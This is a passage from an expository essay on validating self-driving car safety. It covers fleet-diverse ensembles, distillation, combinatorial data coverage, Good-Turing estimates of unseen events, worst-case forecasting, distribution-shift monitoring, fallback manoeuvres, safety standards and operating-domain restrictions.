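None of these driving studies trained ensemble members on datasets from different fleets or places, so they provide no direct evidence for the idea. The closest is the bootstrap sampling in robust imitative planning, but all its samples come from one town. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) compares equal amounts of data from one dataset and from two, but it trains a single model on the pooled data, which includes training data from the dataset used for testing.

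The four best models that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested were developed separately, but all failed when a wall blocked the road. A selector that chose one of them for the whole route would also have failed. This wasn't a test of an ensemble, but it suggests that different designs can share a failure when they learn in similar simulated environments.

Training members on different datasets also causes practical difficulties. Every member has to run on the same car, so a network trained on 32-beam lidar data may need adapting before it can use a 64-beam lidar. Otherwise it may make mistakes in ordinary traffic that carry over to the ensemble's output.

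The warning also becomes harder to interpret. Networks trained on the same data can disagree because that data leaves a question open, but networks from different fleets can also disagree because the fleets followed different rules. A British network and an American one would disagree at every junction about which side of the road to drive on, even though each has plenty of data. Unless developers remove such differences first, the warning comes on too often to be useful.

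The three-fleet example shows how much could be gained if they succeed. A single network fails without warning in 30% of the conditions. If the car slows down whenever the three networks disagree, it fails without warning in only 2.7% of the conditions, those that all three datasets omit. But the networks disagree in 63% of the conditions, and the majority is right in 70% of those, so the car would often slow down unnecessarily. This may be acceptable if the conditions are rare.

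### Agreement on a wrong answer

When an ensemble's members could all have made the same mistake, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the experiment with digits and letters, the members agreed most about the letter I, which was new to them but looked so much like a 1 that their different random starts made little difference. On a motorway at night, five networks might likewise all mistake a pedestrian in dark clothing for a shadow.

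Different datasets reduce this danger only if they differ in the relevant respect. For example, networks trained on data from Arizona, Norway and Singapore could all learn to brake only when the car is already slowing, and then all fail, with high confidence, to brake for the same stop sign.

Networks trained on different data can still share errors if their labels come from the same source. If three companies buy labels from a supplier that marks every person on a bicycle as a vehicle, their networks will all learn the same mistake. Networks built on the same pre-trained vision-language model may also share its errors, even if their driving data came from different continents.

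### Running five networks in one car

An ensemble of M equally sized networks has M times the parameters of one network and needs about M times the computation for each decision. The members can run in parallel if the car has enough processors, but otherwise the delay grows. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce a path. Five such models running one after another would take about 495 milliseconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels about 7.4 metres.

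Robust imitative planning takes more computation than a single prediction because it repeatedly adjusts a plan and rescores it with the ensemble's members. Filos and colleagues found a method twenty times faster, which chooses from a library of 64 typical paths taken from the training data. It worked as well as the full search in familiar scenes but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, probably because the library lacks paths that the expert never needed in training.

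Distillation moves most of the cost from the car to the training centre. Developers run the full ensemble on many recordings and train a single smaller network, the student, to reproduce its combined answers. For braking, the loss on a recording x could be

$$L(x)=\left(h_{\text{student}}(x)-\bar h(x)\right)^2$$

The recordings don't need human labels because the ensemble's predictions serve as labels. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distillation for applications with limited memory, though they don't test it in their experiments.

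The student learns the ensemble's outputs only for conditions in the recordings that developers use for distillation. If the Arizona company distils its own network and its Norwegian partner's using only recordings from Phoenix, the student is not trained on the partner network's outputs for snow and could lack the knowledge that made that network worth adding.

Distilling only the ensemble's average into a student model also removes the warning that disagreement between members provides. Outputs of 0, 0 and 8 m/s² average about 2.7, the same as three outputs of 2.7. Developers can train the student to predict the spread as well, but that prediction is also learned, and nothing in its training ensures that it will be high in a scene unlike anything in the recordings.

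## How can developers find gaps they cannot name, and argue that a system is safe?

Developers can check a dataset for any condition they have thought of. For conditions they have not thought of, they can at best estimate how often one will occur and try to make the car cautious when it does.

### Counting combinations

Suppose developers describe every recorded scene by ten conditions, such as the weather, the light, the type of road and the nearest road user, and each condition has five possible values. That allows 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, different scenes, which is far too many to collect, so developers count combinations of two or three conditions instead. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. They also form 120 triples, each with 125 combinations, for a total of 15,000. Each scene contains 45 of the 1,125 pair combinations, so a few dozen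 well-chosen scenes can include them all.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage of a dataset D as

$$CC^t(D)=\frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where Uᵗ is the set of all possible combinations of t values and Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in D. It also compares two datasets, by the share of combinations in one that the other lacks. If a company compares its cars' latest recordings with its training set this way, a share of zero means that the training set contains every combination the cars have recently met.

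The reason for stopping at small combinations comes from conventional software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs could find more than 90% of failures. Neural networks may not fail in the same way. Checking only pairs would also miss the pedestrian crossing a motorway at night. A training set could include pedestrians at night in cities, motorways at night, and people standing beside broken-down cars on motorways by day, which covers all three pairs, and still have no example of all three conditions together.

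A combination also counts as covered whether the dataset has one example of it or 10,000. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at how often each combination occurs. In their pilot study with classical learning algorithms, an uneven distribution sometimes helped and sometimes hurt performance, and adding more data did not necessarily remove its effects. Slides from a workshop of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describe a similar result for networks that detect aircraft in images. A model trained on 21,151 images from Southern California did worse on images from Northern California, but one trained on 10,849 northern images did just as well on southern images. The researchers looked for an explanation in the pairs of image features that appear in one set but not the other.

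Such counts cannot reveal a condition that is missing from the list. If clothing colour isn't one of the ten conditions, a dataset can cover every combination of the ten and still lack the yellow coats that gave Koopman's team trouble. Developers can easily add colour as an eleventh condition, but only after somebody has discovered that it matters.

### Estimating what a log has missed

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, point out that it is always possible to find another type of traffic scenario. Developers can still estimate how likely the next event is to be of a new kind. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If a log contains n events, and f₁ of them are of a kind that occurs only once in the log, the estimate is

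$$\hat m=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 50 of 10,000 logged events are each the only one of their kind, the probability that the next event is of a new kind is about 0.5%.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the formula as a test that removes each event from the log in turn and checks whether another of the same kind appears among the other 9,999. For 50 events, none does, so 0.5% of the events would have been new to a log of the rest. The next event on the road should be new about as often.

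The estimate does not require knowing the underlying rates. In the earlier long-tail example with unequal rates, a fleet logs about 10,000 rare events in 10 million miles, and about 4,950 of them are of kinds seen only once. The formula gives a 49.5% chance that the next rare event is of a new kind, or one new kind every 2,020 miles, which matches the figure calculated from the true rates.

However, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) explains, such results give only the total probability of everything unseen. The 0.5% might belong to 50 kinds that each make up one event in 10,000, or to 50,000 kinds that each make up one in 10 million. More driving would soon record most of the first group but hardly any of the second. The number of kinds seen exactly twice helps to tell these cases apart, because it would be about 25 in the first and probably zero in the second.

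The formula assumes that the logged events are independent draws from the same distribution as future events. If many cars log the same flood, the flood no longer counts as a kind of event seen only once, and the estimate comes out too low. A log of summers in Phoenix doesn't give a valid estimate for a winter in Oslo. The formula also leaves out events that never enter the log, such as an accident that the detection software cannot recognise.

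The result also depends on what developers count as one kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply the idea to machine learning and extend it to kinds with fewer examples than a set minimum. When they divided the kinds finely, about 95% of the probability fell on kinds with fewer than five examples, both in recordings from wearable motion sensors and in 275 hospital admissions. They take this agreement as evidence that the method is general.

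It more likely reflects how finely they divided the data. If 275 admissions are spread over many diagnosis codes, few codes can reach five admissions. In one of their motion datasets, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the description raised the number of kinds from 14 to 78 without any new recordings. They also calculated these figures from the observed shares, not with the Good-Turing formula, so kinds absent from the data contributed nothing. A fleet that keeps its definitions fixed could use the method to see whether its rate of new kinds is falling, but the absolute number means little on its own.

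### Forecasting the worst case

Good-Turing estimates how often something new will happen, but not how badly the system will handle it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast the worst failure among far more inputs than anyone has tested. For each test question, they measured the probability p that a language model gives a harmful answer. This probability is informative even if the model never actually gave one. They converted it to a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assumed that, among the highest scores, the share S(ψ) of questions scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

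$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to rarer questions.

A carmaker could try the same with the braking that each encounter with a pedestrian requires. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 encounters required more than 4 m/s², ten required more than 5 and one required more than 6. The count falls tenfold with each additional 1 m/s², so the line predicts that one encounter in a million will require more than 8 m/s². If the car can't brake harder than that, the developers can forecast a collision in one of every million encounters without having observed any collisions.

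When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all the settings in their main test of worst cases, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Jones and colleagues assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions asked in use, and they warn that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

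Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied what happens when the system meets a rare kind of input that the test set happens to lack. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in small grid-shaped mazes, and about 0.15% of the mazes contained many traps. A test set of 96 mazes contains 0.15 such mazes on average, so it usually has none, while the 1,920 mazes in simulated deployment contain about three. The line through the ordinary mazes then gives a forecast that is too low. In their analysis, the error for the worst case is approximately

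$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual}\approx T+C-G$$

T is random noise, C comes from any bend in the tail, and G, which is never negative, is the effect of the missing kind. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested. A bend in the tail could also explain that result, so it isn't enough to show that a missing kind was the cause.

A more sophisticated line would not help. If a car brakes for pedestrians at crossings but mistakes a pedestrian on a motorway for a shadow, its record at crossings doesn't reveal the motorway problem. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore keep the forecast and fine-tune the model until its worst cases lie close to the line. This reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 in the mazes and about 60 in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret. But the training data included the rare kinds of case, and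 the tests used new examples of the same kinds. The method hasn't been shown to work for a kind that is missing from the training data as well.

### Comparing the road with the training set

The next chance to find a gap is while the car is driving. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes to store the distribution of each input feature in the training data and compare it with recent input. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

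$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{training}}(x)-F_{\text{recent}}(x)\right|$$

If 10% of the training images are darker than some level but 70% of the recent images are, the distance D is at least 0.6. The system continues while the distance is small, collects more samples when the result is unclear, and hands over to a person or another controller when the distance is large.

The first tests used artificial patterns and computer-network traffic. On one pattern, the distance-based estimate of a simple classifier's accuracy was 77%, but the actual accuracy fell as low as 51%. Such an overestimate is dangerous because the system would have relied on a classifier that was little better than chance.

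In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tested the method on nuImages, a set of labelled street images. They cut out the labelled objects, trained a network to sort them into 23 classes, and measured the distance between training and test images in each class. The network averaged 91% accuracy. It did worst on barriers, at 76%, and barriers also had an unusually large distance. They concluded that distance and accuracy are related, and that a car could use this relationship to check itself continuously.

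The experiment doesn't support the second conclusion. The test images were a random half of the dataset's validation images, so the team never tested a new city, new weather or any other real shift. The comparison shows at most that some classes are more varied and harder than others. The calculation was also too slow to run in a moving car, and the team had not chosen a distance at which the car should react.

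*Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (De Candido, 2023) provides better evidence that statistical tests can detect a shift in driving data. De Candido trained a classifier to tell which of two public collections of highway driving a recording came from. It was right more than 90% of the time, but only about half the time when both samples came from the same collection. The shift also reduced the accuracy of lane-change classification networks by up to 70%.

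These were differences between entire datasets, whereas a rare event may last only seconds. Suppose a car records ten frames a second and compares the last 200 with the training data, and a pedestrian on the motorway is visible in 20 of them. If the other 180 frames look like the training data, the pedestrian can raise the distance by at most 0.1. With 200 independent frames, chance alone produces a distance that large about once in twenty comparisons. The car would also need up to 20 seconds to collect the frames. Comparing distributions is therefore better suited to detecting snow, darkness or a dirty camera than a single pedestrian.

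Other detectors check each image separately, for example by flagging it when the members of an ensemble disagree. They can react much faster. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) reports that deep learning has greatly improved these detectors, but that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

### The seconds after a warning

*SafeML* suggests asking the driver to take over, but a driverless taxi must respond reasonably on its own, even though it hasn't identified what is wrong.

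Braking gently from 45 mph, at 3 m/s², takes nearly 7 seconds and 67 metres, compared with 25 metres for a hard stop. This gives the traffic behind more time to react, but the car may not stop in time to avoid what is ahead. Slowing down without stopping is often the better first step, because a false alarm then delays the car by a few seconds instead of causing a collision from behind. At half the speed, a hard stop takes only about 6 metres, and the sensors have more time to detect details of the unfamiliar object.

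But slowing down isn't always safe. A car that loses speed in the fast lane of a motorway becomes a hazard, and a car that stops on a flooding road may still be there when the water rises. To leave the road, the car has to find a gap in the traffic and a clear shoulder, using the same perception that has just proved doubtful. A warning is most useful if the fallback depends on that perception as little as possible, for example by using radar that measures distance without classifying the object.

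### What the standards require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that a car causes even though nothing in it is broken. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) outlines the standard's procedure, in which developers decide how much risk is acceptable, look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system. Otherwise they may release it, but they must keep looking for problems while it is in operation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that this monitoring includes checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

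*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers have to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but doesn't provide figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, so developers have to find these figures themselves.

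Developers also have to consider that some dangers tend to occur together. Suppose a car encounters a pedestrian crossing a motorway once every million miles, and a quarter of all miles are driven in the dark. If crossings were independent of darkness, the car would encounter one in the dark once every 4 million miles. If three quarters of crossings happen in the dark, it would encounter one about every 1.3 million miles, three times as often.

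Two other standards deal more directly with data and the safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It sets out a life cycle for datasets, in which developers write requirements for the data, collect it, check it against those requirements and maintain it after release. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe. It doesn't set a pass mark such as a number of miles, so a lot depends on how critically someone examines the argument.

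The following argument about unknown events uses invented numbers for self-driving cars. The cars meet a rare event every 1,000 miles, and 0.5% of these events are of a new kind, so they meet a new kind every 200,000 miles. They handle nine in ten of these safely, which leaves one failure every 2 million miles. One failure in twenty injures someone, so new kinds of event cause one injury every 40 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figures imply a reported injury about every 1.3 million miles for human drivers, so the cars would look very safe.

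The first two numbers can come from the log, but the "nine in ten" is a guess, because nobody has examples of events that haven't happened yet. Developers could estimate it by leaving events out, as in Hsu's explanation. They would remove one of the kinds seen once from the training data, retrain the policy, test it on a simulation of that event, and repeat for the other 49. Retraining fifty times takes a lot of compute, but they could leave out several kinds at once to reduce the number of runs. This would give them a measured figure to use instead of the guess, though it would be too optimistic if the kinds nobody has recorded are stranger than those recorded once.

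### Collecting data to cover the domain

Dietterich argues that safety engineers start by defining the operating domain. They divide it into scenarios, work out the likelihood and severity of harm in each, and then design a system to keep the risk acceptable. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, usually start by gathering as much data as possible, often from recordings made for other purposes. If cars later spend their time in conditions that the data barely covers, the model's error there can be arbitrarily large.

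He therefore proposes collecting data deliberately until every scenario has good coverage, however rare it is in traffic, and then checking how the network behaves between the examples. For two neighbouring training examples x₁ and x₂, the check is to find

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\left|f(\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2)-\alpha f(x_1)-(1-\alpha)f(x_2)\right|$$

If this is small, the network's output doesn't jump between the two examples. For instance, if it brakes at 8 m/s² for a pedestrian 20 metres away and at 6 m/s² for one 30 metres away, it should brake at about 7 m/s² at 25 metres. The check works for inputs such as distance and speed. It means much less for camera images, because mixing two of them produces a double exposure, not a pedestrian halfway between. Dietterich also notes that the available methods for computing this quantity may not scale.

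The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda from the US scientific academies, takes a similar position. It holds that training data is in effect the specification of a learned component, so engineers should write requirements for the data before they collect it, and it calls for better tools to do this. It also finds that very few public datasets exist for safety-critical uses. New ones should divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. A system would pass if its risk stayed below a tolerated level for every plausible mix P of scenarios:

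$$\max_{p\in P}\sum_s p_s\,r_s\le r_{\text{tolerated}}$$

Here pₛ is the probability of scenario s and rₛ is the expected harm if it occurs. The invented robotaxi that did badly only beside closed lanes shows why the mix of scenarios matters. With closed lanes on one mile in a thousand, its overall crash rate was 82% below the human rate. If closed lanes increase to one mile in a hundred, the same software has 1.08 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.04 for human drivers.

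This approach is again limited to a list, because developers can only collect data for scenarios they have named. The National Academies acknowledge that designers find it hard to anticipate how something new will enter the domain. Dietterich proposes counting anomalies and near misses in operation and treating the design as never finished. He includes near misses that a car would not normally detect. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car measures more than 2 metres and logs nothing, but it would have come too close if the pedestrian had stood still. Software could find such cases by replaying encounters without the other person's evasive movement, and some of the cases would be of kinds that nobody had listed. The software would need a good model of what the person would otherwise have done, and Dietterich says that methods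 for this still have to be developed.

### Driving in fewer conditions

If developers can't cover a condition, they can keep the car away from it. This works within hours and requires no new training data. It also makes the remaining domain easier to cover. If developers exclude two of the five values for each of the ten conditions, the number of possible scenes falls from about 9.8 million to 59,049, and the number of pairs of values from 1,125 to 405. The drawback is that the service stops when it snows, or avoids the fastest route.

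How well a restriction works depends on how the car checks it. A map and a clock are enough to keep a car off freeways or off the road at night. But rain can start mid-trip, and a ban on flooded roads only works if the car recognises a flood, which it may be unable to do. Developers can instead use a restriction that doesn't depend on the car's perception, as Waymo did for floods, but it has to be broader than Waymo's apparently was.

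A restriction also applies only to the car. A company can exclude pedestrians on motorways from its declared operating domain, but people will still walk onto motorways. The only restriction that reliably prevents the car from encountering them there is to keep it off motorways.

Suppose that a car unintentionally leaves its operating domain once every 10,000 miles and detects this 99% of the time. It then fails to detect an exit about once every million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the car detects at least 99% of exits, developers would need 299 independent examples without a miss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Those examples have to come from the conditions that developers excluded because they lacked recordings. Detecting such conditions is somewhat easier than learning to drive in them, because the car only has to recognise snow, not corner in it. The National Academies list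 operating-domain detection among the kinds of learned component that still need benchmark datasets.

Developers also have to give the car some ability to drive outside its domain after it notices that it has left. For example, a car that is on a bridge when snow begins has to drive in snow until it can stop somewhere safe.
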